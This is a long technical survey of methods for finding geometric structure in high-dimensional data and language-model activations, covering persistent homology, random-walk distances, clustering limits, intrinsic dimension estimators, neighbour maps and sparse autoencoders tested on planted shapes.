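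Hiraoka and colleagues proved that as noisy dimensions are added to a fixed number of points, all pairwise distances approach the same value, so the points approach the corners of a regular simplex. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, all the edges of such a simplex appear at the same threshold, which fills in the whole simplex at once. The births and deaths of loops therefore grow with √d while their persistence stays bounded, so the ratio of each loop's persistence to its death tends to zero.

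The outcome is worse under the Čech rule, which places a ball around each point and fills in a triangle only when its three balls share a common point. The corners of a regular simplex then produce holes of many dimensions. The persistence of these holes grows as √d, so holes caused by noise look more convincing as the dimension of the space increases. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the limiting formula gives a persistence, measured in ball radius, of about 0.35 for false loops and 0.09 for false three-dimensional holes.

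Hiraoka and colleagues illustrated the theorem by sampling 500 random points from a flat square and adding noise with a variance of 0.00001 per coordinate in 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 dimensions. The loops in the diagram moved steadily away from their original positions. A filled square has no real hole, so those loops were accidental gaps between points from the start. The experiment confirms the shift in births and deaths, but the evidence that noise can hide a real ring comes from Damrich and colleagues.

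Both analyses use noise that is independent in every coordinate. In an activation, much of what obscures one feature is the other features added to it. These other features can vary far more in some directions than in others, and can have holes of their own. The formulas above therefore help explain how noise affects distances, but they cannot predict the noise level at which a ring in a particular model would disappear.

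### Distances from random walks

Noise makes long distances nearly useless before short ones, because a point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from its own part of the shape. Damrich and colleagues therefore kept the persistence computation but replaced the distances. They connected each point to its k nearest neighbours, usually 15 or 100, and based the new distances on how easily a random walk along those connections gets from one point to another.

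Measuring distance by the shortest path instead is unreliable, because a single false connection across the ring shortens many paths at once. Damrich and colleagues showed this by adding ten random connections to the neighbour graph of a noisy circle. The shortest-path distances changed a lot, while distances based on random walks stayed nearly the same, because a random walk seldom takes one of the ten shortcuts.

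They recommend two of these random-walk distances, which they call spectral because both come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph. The diffusion distance compares where two walks are likely to be after t steps, if one starts at each point. The effective resistance starts from the average round trip:

(Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ)/vol(G)

Here Hᵢⱼ is the average number of steps a walker needs to get from point i to point j, and vol(G) is the sum of all points' connection counts. On large graphs the formula's value approaches 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, where dᵢ is the number of connections at point i, so it reflects little except how many connections the two points have. A corrected version subtracts those two terms and makes a small adjustment for direct neighbours. Damrich and colleagues proved that the corrected value is the sum of squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest walk lengths.

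On the circle in 50 dimensions, the diffusion distance and the effective resistance kept a near-perfect score up to a noise level of about 0.3, while ordinary distances scored zero from 0.2 onward. The first two measures also worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as ordinary distances before they failed.

The improvement also held for measurements of gene activity in single cells, where biologists expect loops such as the cell division cycle. One dataset covers 1,787 malaria parasites and 5,156 genes, a dimension comparable to that of a language model's activations. It should contain two loops, one for replication in red blood cells and one for transmission between host and mosquito. Persistent homology did not identify the two loops correctly using the original distances, but it did using either random-walk distance, with scores above 0.9. Across all six datasets, the random-walk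 methods scored higher than their competitors.

The improvement depends on dense sampling. On a torus with 1,000 points, effective resistance only matched ordinary distances at finding the loops, and diffusion distance did worse. With more points, both again beat ordinary distances. Damrich and colleagues also have no proof that random-walk distances overcome the problem. They reported results with the best settings for each dataset, which they could pick only because they knew the correct answer. Choosing settings this way matters less for effective resistance, for which they tried two settings, than for the distance-to-measure method, for which they tried 24.

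In an unlabelled search, someone must also decide how many points in the diagram count as real holes. A simple automatic rule is to sort the holes by persistence and cut at the widest gap. Damrich and colleagues tried this with Fermat distances, another alternative to ordinary distance, on a circle in 50 dimensions with a noise level of 0.3. The rule gave the correct count of one loop in nine of ten runs, but in eight of those nine the loop it picked was plainly noise. They also found persistent but implausible loops in the gene data, which they could identify only by examining the points that formed each loop. An automated count can therefore be correct even when the holes counted are noise, and in this study someone had to look at plots to notice.

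### Projecting before measuring

If most of the noise lies outside the shape's own dimensions, projecting it away should help. Hiraoka and colleagues propose normalised PCA, which keeps the first s principal components and rescales each to the same variance. They prove that the births and deaths then stay within a bounded range, no matter how many noisy dimensions there are.

A bounded persistence diagram can still be wrong. The proof by Hiraoka and colleagues takes the dimension to infinity with a fixed number of points, and in that limit the noise determines the principal components. After projection, the average squared distance is 2s for every pair of points, regardless of their original distance. The researchers acknowledge that the original geometry is lost.

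PCA does much better when the shape has more variance than the noise in any one direction. The circle in 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 0.5 along each of its two directions, compared with 0.0025 for the noise, so with 1,000 points PCA would find its plane easily. Within that plane the noise adds only 0.01 to each squared distance, and the loop is obvious again. Persistent homology on the raw distances can therefore miss a ring that would be obvious in a plot of the first two components.

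Choosing s is difficult. In tests by Damrich and colleagues, keeping too many components let noise back in, and keeping too few flattened the shape. The rescaling brought no consistent benefit. Overall, PCA performed about as well as effective resistance on the circle and worse on two harder shapes, a pair of linked circles and a ring pinched nearly into a figure eight.

### The price of higher holes

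Even without noise, a shape of higher intrinsic dimension needs many more sample points. Growing balls can reveal a hole only if the sample leaves no large gaps in the shape around it. Halving the allowed gap doubles the number of points needed on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 16 on a four-dimensional shape.

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger turned this into a guarantee in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples* (2008). They draw points uniformly from the shape, place a ball of radius ε around each and ask when the union of the balls has the same homology as the shape. The balls' radius must be less than half the shape's reach, which is roughly how far one can move away from the shape before two of its points are equally near. A sphere's reach is its radius. The sufficient number of points is proportional, up to a logarithmic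 factor, to the volume of the shape divided by the volume of a small ball of the same intrinsic dimension. For spheres of radius 1, balls of radius 0.4 and 90% confidence, their formula gives the following values.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Points that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 200 |
| Surface of an ordinary ball | 2 | 3,900 |
| Surface of a four-dimensional ball | 3 | 61,000 |
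| Surface of a five-dimensional ball | 4 | 860,000 |

The formula does not include the dimension of the surrounding space because the points have no noise. Fewer points than the formula requires can also be enough. Eight well-placed points were enough for a three-dimensional hole, and random samples will often succeed with fewer than the guaranteed number.

*Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2012) proves lower bounds showing that no method can avoid the exponential growth. The proof compares two shapes that are identical except in one small patch, where one has an extra hole. If no sample point falls in the patch, no method can tell the shapes apart. A patch of width τ on a shape of intrinsic dimension k holds a share of the points proportional to τᵏ, so the required sample size grows at least as fast as (1/τ)ᵏ.

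Computing time also rises steeply with the dimension of the hole. To detect when a loop has filled in, the program has to consider triangles, and 1,000 points form about 1.7 × 10⁸ of them. A void requires groups of four points (about 4 × 10¹⁰), and a three-dimensional hole requires groups of five (about 8 × 10¹²). Good software avoids listing every group, but the worst-case time still grows as n³⁽ᵟ⁺¹⁾ for n points and holes of dimension δ, which is n⁶ for loops and n¹² for three-dimensional holes.

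Damrich and colleagues used Ripser, a fast program for computing persistent homology. On 1,000 noiseless points from a sphere, it took 1.3 seconds to compute loops and an average of 78 minutes to compute voids as well. On a circle, doubling the points from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the time for loops from 12 seconds to nearly two minutes. They never computed holes of dimension three or higher.

Looking for such holes therefore requires a subsample, which loses the dense sampling that random-walk distances depend on. Damrich and colleagues suggest computing those distances on all the points first and then subsampling the distance matrix, but they leave that for future work.

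## Clustering, dimension estimates and neighbour maps in high dimensions

Persistent homology is too slow for holes of dimension three or higher, and it misses every shape that has no holes. Three other families of algorithms run on far more points and do not depend on holes. Clustering sorts the points into groups, dimension estimators return the number of coordinates needed to describe the point cloud, and neighbour maps redraw it in a few dimensions. Most of these algorithms return an answer even when the data lack the structure they assume, so their failures are easy to overlook.

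### Four ways to form clusters

The simplest clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their assigned centres, so the method works best on round groups of similar width. The user chooses k, and the algorithm returns k groups even if the data have no distinct groups.

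Suppose a model represents the time of the week as an evenly filled ring. The best k-means solution for k = 7 cuts the ring into seven equal arcs, whose centres account for 93% of the variance. Rotating all the cuts together leaves the score unchanged, so they need not fall at midnight, and a run from a different starting position will probably put them elsewhere. The arcs therefore need not match the seven days, though someone could easily assume they do.

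HDBSCAN treats clusters as dense regions separated by sparser ones, and it doesn't need the number of clusters, k, in advance. For each point, it measures the distance to a near neighbour, for example the fifth-nearest, which is short where the points are dense. The length of a link between two points is the distance between them or either point's neighbour distance, whichever is largest. HDBSCAN links points in order of this length, shortest first, which produces a tree of groups that merge as the allowed length grows. It keeps the groups that last longest and leaves scattered points unclustered. The evenly filled ring has no sparse stretch, so there is no good place to divide it.

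Spectral clustering builds a graph by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours, takes new coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and runs k-means on those coordinates. Unlike k-means on the original coordinates, it can separate a ring from a larger ring around it, because membership depends on chains of neighbours instead of distance to a centre. Theorists often use the same name for a simpler method, k-means on the top principal components.

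K-subspace clustering replaces the cluster centres of k-means with flat subspaces. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace with PCA, and repeats. It suits the cloud in which every point lies on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, because two planes fit the data exactly. It fails on the torus, because every point lies at distance 1 from both planes and so can't be assigned to the nearer one.

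In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied a related probabilistic method to two open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They divided the activations into up to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions. They chose the number ten as a setting, so it is not an estimate of dimension. A broad concept such as emotion usually covered several neighbouring regions.

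### When a split is too faint to find

All four methods, like persistent homology, rely on distances, which high-dimensional noise makes nearly equal. Among 10,000 points drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, the nearest to any given point is about 87 away and the farthest about 94.

For one simple case, theory gives an exact limit on what PCA can find. Take n points in d dimensions, half from each of two Gaussian clusters with centres at μ and −μ and noise variance σ² in every direction. When n and d are both large, PCA detects the split only if

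‖μ‖²/σ² > √(d/n)

This is the two-cluster case of a condition in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018). The limit exists because noise is uneven in a finite sample. With 1,000 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the sample variance in some direction is 9.1 times the true variance by chance, and a faint split does not stand out from such directions.

| Points in 4,096 dimensions | √(d/n) | Smallest offset ‖μ‖ | Distance between centres |
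|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 1.42σ | 2.85σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.064 | 0.25σ | 0.51σ |

A thousand times more data therefore reduces the necessary distance by a factor of only 5.6. No other method would do much better, since *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (2015) gives √(d/n) as the statistical limit for any test when the difference between the clusters is spread over most coordinates.

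Detecting that there are two groups is easier than assigning each point to the right one. Two equal Gaussians have a single combined peak unless their centres are more than 2σ apart, so with a million points PCA can find the direction separating them even when the histogram along it has only one peak. At the threshold in the table's last row, even someone who knew the exact direction would assign only 60% of the points correctly. PCA also detects only the extra variance, which a single Gaussian cloud stretched along one direction would produce too. Ruling that out takes a further test, such as the kurtosis search described earlier.

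Computation becomes a second obstacle when there are many clusters. *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016) finds that when n points in d dimensions form more than 4 + 2√(n/d) clusters, the best possible inference could recover clusters that known algorithms miss. In 4,096 dimensions, this starts at 5 clusters for 1,000 points and at 36 for a million. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) conjectures that finding these missed clusters is computationally hard. Language models represent far more than 36 features, but their activations are sums of features rather than draws from a Gaussian mixture, so the formula gives only a rough indication of the difficulty.

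### A continuum sorted into groups

These thresholds assume that clusters exist. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for clusters in DeepRx, a network that recovers transmitted bits from a radio signal, but it apparently had none. For each input, they summarised the activation values in every channel of a layer, then clustered the summaries with HDBSCAN.

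With the settings that earlier work recommended, clustering on a simple summary of the activations left 59% to 97% of the inputs unclustered, and the share grew with the amount of data. A more detailed summary did not fix this. When the researchers changed the settings to leave out fewer inputs, nearly all the data fell into one large cluster, and two measures of cluster quality stayed close to zero. On raw activations, HDBSCAN left every input unclustered, probably because of their high dimension.

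A two-dimensional map of the summaries showed a continuous path ordered by signal-to-noise ratio. This is plausible for a receiver, since conventional designs also adapt gradually as a signal gets weaker. The exact shape of the path is less certain because it depended partly on preprocessing. The simple summary gave one path, while the detailed summary gave two that met at low signal-to-noise ratios.

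k-means would have divided the same continuum into weak, medium and strong signals without any warning. HDBSCAN did give a warning, in the form of unclustered points and a single giant cluster, but only because the researchers reported both. They note that the paper that introduced the method did not analyse its unclustered inputs. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, 73% to 95% of inputs stayed unclustered in their own runs with the simple summary.

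The clusters were still useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. With the detailed summaries, HDBSCAN assigned 79% of new but familiar inputs to a cluster, but only two inputs from radio conditions outside the training range. However, recognising unfamiliar inputs requires only the boundary of the familiar data, so this result is weak evidence that the data contains separate groups.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

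For continuous structure, it is more natural to ask how many coordinates it has. Most studies that estimate this number for neural networks use TwoNN, which is based on the distances r₁ and r₂ between a point and its two nearest neighbours (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017, *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*).

Suppose the shape has intrinsic dimension d and the points are evenly spread around the chosen point, at least as far as its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. A ball m times narrower has a share m⁻ᵈ of the volume. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore satisfies

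P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ, or −ln P(μ > m) = d ln m

The density cancels out, so it may vary across the shape. To estimate d, we plot −ln(1 − F) against ln μ for each point, where μ is the point's ratio and F is the share of points with ratios at or below μ. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted through the origin.

For example, five points might have ratios 1.15, 1.25, 1.60, 2.20 and 3.50. The largest ratio has F = 1, which makes the logarithm infinite, so we drop that point.

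| μ | F | ln μ | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.2 | 0.140 | 0.223 |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.223 | 0.511 |
| 1.60 | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| 2.20 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 1.609 |

The fitted slope is 2.02, which suggests a surface. Five points are far too few in practice, but the calculation is the same for 10,000.

Facco and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It returned 2.01, close to the sheet's true dimension of 2. On a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges, it returned 13.91. Outliers made it less accurate. On a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, it returned 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth, so they recommend dropping that tenth.

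Local PCA is an older alternative that applies PCA to each point's neighbourhood and counts the large components. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that the count can depend heavily on the threshold for "large", and that the best settings for one benchmark dataset often did not carry over to others.

### Bias from dimension, noise and sample size

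In d dimensions, half of all ratios are above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for a surface, 1.19 in four dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0002 in 4,096. When the dimension is high, a small error in the ratios therefore causes a large error in the estimate. The assumption of even density also fails in high dimensions, because a point's nearest neighbours are far away. For 10,000 points from the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian cloud described above, a rough calculation from the spacing of the nearest distances gives an estimate of about 400, a tenth of the true value.

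Simulations by Schulte and Rügamer (2026) in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* confirmed that the underestimate of intrinsic dimension grows drastically with the true dimension. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that uneven sampling makes the underestimate worse on high-dimensional spheres and balls.

Noise pushes the estimate up instead. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a flat plane and added faint noise in 20 other directions. Using about 1,000 points at a time, they correctly estimated the dimension as 2. With more points the estimate rose, because the nearest neighbours became so close that the noise was no longer small compared with the distance between them. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sizes over which the estimate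 stays constant.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduces an extension called Gride, which compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th and the 128th. Gride is less sensitive to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale without discarding data.

### What the estimates have found in language models

Dimension estimates for language models are usually small. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports TwoNN peaks of 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of 5 to 38 in models with up to 4,096 dimensions. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that the estimates peak in the middle layers.

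Even taken at face value, these intrinsic dimensions of well over four don't show that any single feature has four dimensions, because the dimensions of independent features add up. An accurate estimate would be 20 both for a sum of 20 independent rings in separate planes and for a single 20-dimensional feature.

The estimated dimension also depends on the choice of text. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 4,096 dimensions. They applied Gride, with the 64th and 128th neighbours, to 10,000 activations from each class and found a much higher dimension for nouns in nearly every layer. When they instead used 25 different words from each class, with 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

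Their explanation is that activations for the same word lie close together. The unmatched prepositions came from about 43 words, with an average of 233 occurrences each, so all 128 neighbours could be the same preposition. The nouns came from more than 2,600 words, with about four occurrences each, so nearly all their neighbours were other nouns. The first comparison had therefore measured variation within a word for prepositions and between words for nouns. For N activations and k neighbours, the change from within-word to between-word variation begins at N/k different words, which is 78 here. Osman and colleagues found this change at the predicted point for every neighbourhood size they tried.

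Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection. They prove that a Lipschitz map, which cannot stretch distances by more than a fixed factor, cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Network layers are Lipschitz maps, though attention requires some care. Yet the estimates rise over the early layers of both language and vision models. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

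The proof concerns the limit of zero distance, but a practical estimate always uses a larger scale. Suppose 100 points fill a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide. Their nearest neighbours lie almost entirely along its length, so TwoNN returns about 1. A layer that stretches the width by a factor of 1,000 turns the strip into a square, and TwoNN returns about 2. The true dimension was 2 throughout, but the layer made the width large enough to affect the distances between neighbours. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in the geometry of the data, though not in its intrinsic dimension.

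The limit of zero distance is not very informative for language models. Text consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a model has only countably many possible inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer point out that the exact dimension of its activations is zero. Binnie and colleagues explain that a finite sample is also ambiguous, because a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through every point. A dimension estimate is therefore meaningful only with a scale and an assumption about how sharply the shape may bend.

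Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what causes the layer pattern. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimates. The estimates also rise and fall with the entropy of the PCA variances, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. This would make the estimates closer to a span dimension than an intrinsic one.

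Some alternative estimates directly measure how variance is spread across directions. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derives one from a Gaussian cloud with a different variance in each direction, after finding that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of synthetic data. By this measure, a cloud with equal variance in m directions and none elsewhere has dimension m. A variance-based measure therefore gives the dimension of an evenly filled ring's span, not its intrinsic dimension. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) argues more generally that intrinsic dimension and measures of rank quantify different properties and need not agree.

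Even a correct intrinsic dimension does not determine a structure's shape. For example, a filled simplex with five corners and a sum of four independent rings both have intrinsic dimension 4.

### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

All these estimators assume that the data lie on or near a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that assumption on token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. They counted the other embeddings within a radius r of a token's embedding. On a smooth manifold, that count grows as r to the power of the dimension, so a plot of its logarithm against ln r is a straight line. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly.

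The test rejected it at 68 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B, and similar numbers in two other models, or between 0.10% and 0.14% of each vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall but not rise as the radius grows. They rejected this structure at fewer tokens, 19 in GPT-2 and none in Pythia 6.9B.

A few exceptional points can violate a mathematical definition, but they may not matter to a researcher studying one concept. The test also cannot distinguish a true corner or crossing from a smooth surface with a sharp bend. It applies only at radii below a limit set by the curvature, and Robinson and colleagues chose that limit by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. More broadly, they argue that the dimension varies too much from token to token for all tokens to lie on one manifold. In GPT-2, the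 middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531, with a median of 389.

A reply, *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026), attributes much of this variation to unusually short embedding vectors. These lie near the origin, so a long embedding is about equally far from all of them, and near-equal distances produce high dimension estimates. With a different estimator, the median estimate for GPT-2 was 52, and 22% of tokens had estimates above 300. Removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings lowered the median to 24 and left no token above 300. Rescaling all embeddings to the same length also gave a median of 24.

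The reply hardly changes the formal rejections. A check of 4,000 tokens found three before the removal and two after. The evidence for very high local dimensions is therefore weak, but there is still evidence for a small number of irregular points. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) adopts a weaker assumption, that each small neighbourhood lies near a manifold or a few of them. Most local estimators need only this assumption, which does not imply that the whole vocabulary forms one smooth shape.

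### What neighbour maps preserve

A neighbour map gives each point new coordinates, chosen to keep some relation between nearby points. The methods differ in which relation that is.

- **Isomap** connects each point to its nearest neighbours, measures the shortest path between every pair, and looks for coordinates whose straight-line distances match those paths. It can unroll a Swiss roll. A hole in the sheet forces paths to go around it and distorts the map, as do false connections.
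- **Diffusion maps** take coordinates from the eigenvectors of a random walk on the neighbour graph. Distances in the full map equal the diffusion distances from the previous section.
- **t-SNE** converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, and moves points around, usually in a plane, until the probabilities there are similar. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count.
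- **UMAP** pulls connected points together and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. Like t-SNE, it adapts to the local density, so the size of a group and the gaps between groups mean little in either map.

Isomap and diffusion maps can return four or more coordinates, so they might detect shapes that can't be plotted. A diffusion map works well on a dense, even sample of the torus, where its four leading coordinates are cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b. But for a flat ring, the four leading coordinates are cos a, sin a, cos 2a and sin 2a, with the last two scaled down. Apart from the scaling, this is the closed curve with b = 2a, which spans four dimensions, so the map preserves the ring's intrinsic dimension but doubles its span dimension. A torus also gives these same four coordinates first if one of its rings is less than half as wide as the other, and the smaller ring appears only in later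 coordinates.

A map in a plane cannot preserve the distances between the five corners of a regular simplex, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another. Any planar map of a torus or a sphere's surface must also tear the surface or fold it over, because a continuous map would put at least two different points in the same place.

Neighbour maps can also tear shapes and show false groups when the plane has enough room for the data. Kobak and Linderman (2021) applied t-SNE and UMAP to points from a slightly noisy circle. Both programs failed to return a closed ring when they started from random positions, but preserved the ring when the starting positions were based on the data's large-scale layout. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, and the map showed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2.

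Neither program reports that a map is unsuitable. Robinson and colleagues criticise manifold learning in general for this, because the algorithms fit a smooth structure to any data without testing whether the data has one. Running a clustering algorithm on the map makes the problem worse. When Tuononen and colleagues applied UMAP before HDBSCAN, they usually got more clusters and more unclustered inputs. A few settings clustered almost all inputs, but the results varied so much between layers and settings that they dropped UMAP.

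Researchers who use these maps to display gene activity in single cells disagree about how well the maps preserve the data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics*, argued that reducing such data to two dimensions distorts them too much for exploratory analysis. They fitted cells to the outline of an elephant and found that, on their measures, this map preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that those measures were inadequate, and showed that t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant on measures of whether neighbours and cell types stay together. Lause and colleagues agreed, however, that the maps do not represent high-dimensional distances. A gap or a loop in a map is therefore a reason to check the distances between the same points in the original space.

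## Tests on planted shapes that have been added together

Distances in the original space can help check a map only if they reflect the shape being studied. When an activation is a sum of several features, the distance between two activations depends on all the features in both, so a method applied directly to the activations can at best recover the shape of the sum. To test whether algorithms can recover the individual shapes, researchers plant known shapes in a high-dimensional space, add points from them together, and give the algorithm only the sums.

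### The shape of a sum

Bhalla and colleagues call the model behind these tests an additive mixture of manifolds. It is the sum of shapes in Modell's formula, with only a few of the shapes present in any one input:

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the i in S, with |S| ≪ m

There are m manifolds in total, and S is the small set of them present in a given input. Each mᵢ is a point on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. Bhalla and colleagues use this model because it provides a known answer to score against, and they don't claim that networks follow it.

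The benchmark has eight types of shape: line segments, circles, helices, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and Swiss rolls. It includes six versions of each, and all 48 shapes are rescaled to the same average size and placed in their own randomly oriented subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Every input is the sum of one point from each of four shapes chosen uniformly at random, plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001.

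None of the 48 shapes has an intrinsic dimension above two, but the raw cloud does, because locating an input takes the coordinates of all four of its shapes, or 6.5 numbers on average. There are also 194,580 ways to choose four shapes from 48, and each choice produces a different sum. The two million training points average about ten per combination, far too few to show the shape of any one sum.

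Subspace clustering fails here, as it does on the torus, because every point belongs to a sum of subspaces and so has no single correct label. Methods that cover the cloud with landmark points can also miss the individual shapes. Suppose two shapes lie in perpendicular subspaces, and every point of the second is at least δ from zero. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if all the landmarks are within ε of the combined cloud, each is at least δ − ε from the first shape. On the torus with two rings of radius 1, landmarks can cover the surface well without any of them being near either ring.

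Bhalla and colleagues use the word "superposition" only when the span dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space. Their benchmark has no superposition by that definition, since its span dimensions add up to at most 126. The noise is also faint, so a single linear map could in principle separate all 48 shapes, and too few dimensions would not explain a method's failure on this benchmark.

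### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE has captured a shape of span dimension k if some fixed group of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. In tiling, each atom covers a separate patch of the shape, so the active atom changes as a point moves along it. Bhalla and colleagues call this strict form of tiling "shattering". In dilution, several atoms cover each patch and their ranges overlap heavily, so the total number of atoms is much larger than k. Capture, tiling and dilution can all give a low reconstruction error.

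A common training penalty, on the sum of an SAE's weights, favours tiling. If a point of length t lies halfway between two perpendicular atoms, rebuilding it takes a weight of t/√2 on each, for a total of 1.41t. A third atom that points straight at it needs a weight of only t, so adding that atom lowers the penalty even though the first two already span the plane. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that the penalty favours tiling for features that fill a whole sphere in two or more dimensions, provided the penalty is not too large and the weights are optimal for each input. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest weights and do not penalise their size. In a toy model in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs slightly lower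 their loss by tiling a circle, possibly to the detriment of rarer features.

Tiling becomes expensive as the span dimension grows. Suppose a feature fills at least a patch of a sphere of radius t in k dimensions, and the SAE may use only L atoms on it at a time, with L less than k. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an error of at most ε then requires a number of atoms of at least

C (t/ε)^((k − L)/L)

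where C does not depend on ε. For a four-dimensional feature and one atom at a time, halving the error multiplies this bound by eight. With two atoms at a time it doubles the bound, and with four at a time, four atoms are enough for zero error. A thin curve is much cheaper to tile because it fills no such patch. For the closed curve in four dimensions with b = 2a, halving the error only doubles the number of atoms.

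Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs on their benchmark, each with 512 atoms and a different budget of between 3 and 25 active atoms per input. To score capture, they picked the few atoms whose directions best matched a planted shape, kept only those atoms' weights, and measured how much of the shape's true contribution those atoms rebuilt. The score peaked at a budget of about four. Large budgets led to dilution, with many redundant atoms active on each point.

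Each input contains four shapes, which together span about ten dimensions. Four active atoms cannot carry ten coordinates, so the peak at four cannot mean that every shape was fully captured. Weights in an ordinary SAE also cannot be negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Bhalla and colleagues centred all their shapes on zero, and a ring centred there needs at least three atoms.

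### When the right atoms win

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a condition under which capture succeeds. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary. Suppose some k atoms exactly span a shape's subspace, the SAE rebuilds the shape's points to within λ, and

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

An idealised decoder then captures the shape, with an error proportional to λ. The limit on μ is 0.33 for a circle, 0.20 for a sphere and 0.14 for a shape that spans four dimensions.

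This decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the atom best aligned with the part of the point not yet accounted for. Suppose a point is a weighted sum of the k correct atoms, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. The atom with that weight has an inner product with the point of at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other correct atoms can cancel at most μ. Any atom outside the group has an inner product of at most kμ. The decoder is therefore certain to pick a correct atom if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to the condition above.

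The condition is hard to meet in the benchmark. Among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of about 0.38, which is already too high for a circle. The theorem also covers only one shape at a time. For a sum that spans ten dimensions, the same argument requires μ below 0.053, but 512 directions in 128 dimensions always include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.077. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decoder may still succeed without it. The theorem also assumes that a spanning group already exists and that weights can be negative. It does not show that training would find such a group. A dictionary that tiles a shape finely breaks the condition because neighbouring atoms point in nearly the same direction.

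### Grouping atoms by when they fire

If an SAE has spread a shape over many atoms, someone has to put those atoms back together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because atoms that capture a shape may be perpendicular and atoms on distant patches may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which atoms are active together, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

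1. Replace each atom's weight with s = +1 if the atom is active and s = −1 if it is not.
2. Fit the probability of each on–off pattern as p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ). The field hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how two atoms are related once the states of all the others are fixed, and it is zero exactly when they are then independent. An exact fit would require a sum over 2⁵¹² patterns, so the program instead fits how well the other atoms predict each atom's state.
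3. Treat |Jᵢⱼ| as the strength of the link between two atoms, and run a standard algorithm that looks for communities, meaning groups with stronger links inside than outside.
4. Run PCA on each group's weights, and look for a sharp drop in variance after a few components.

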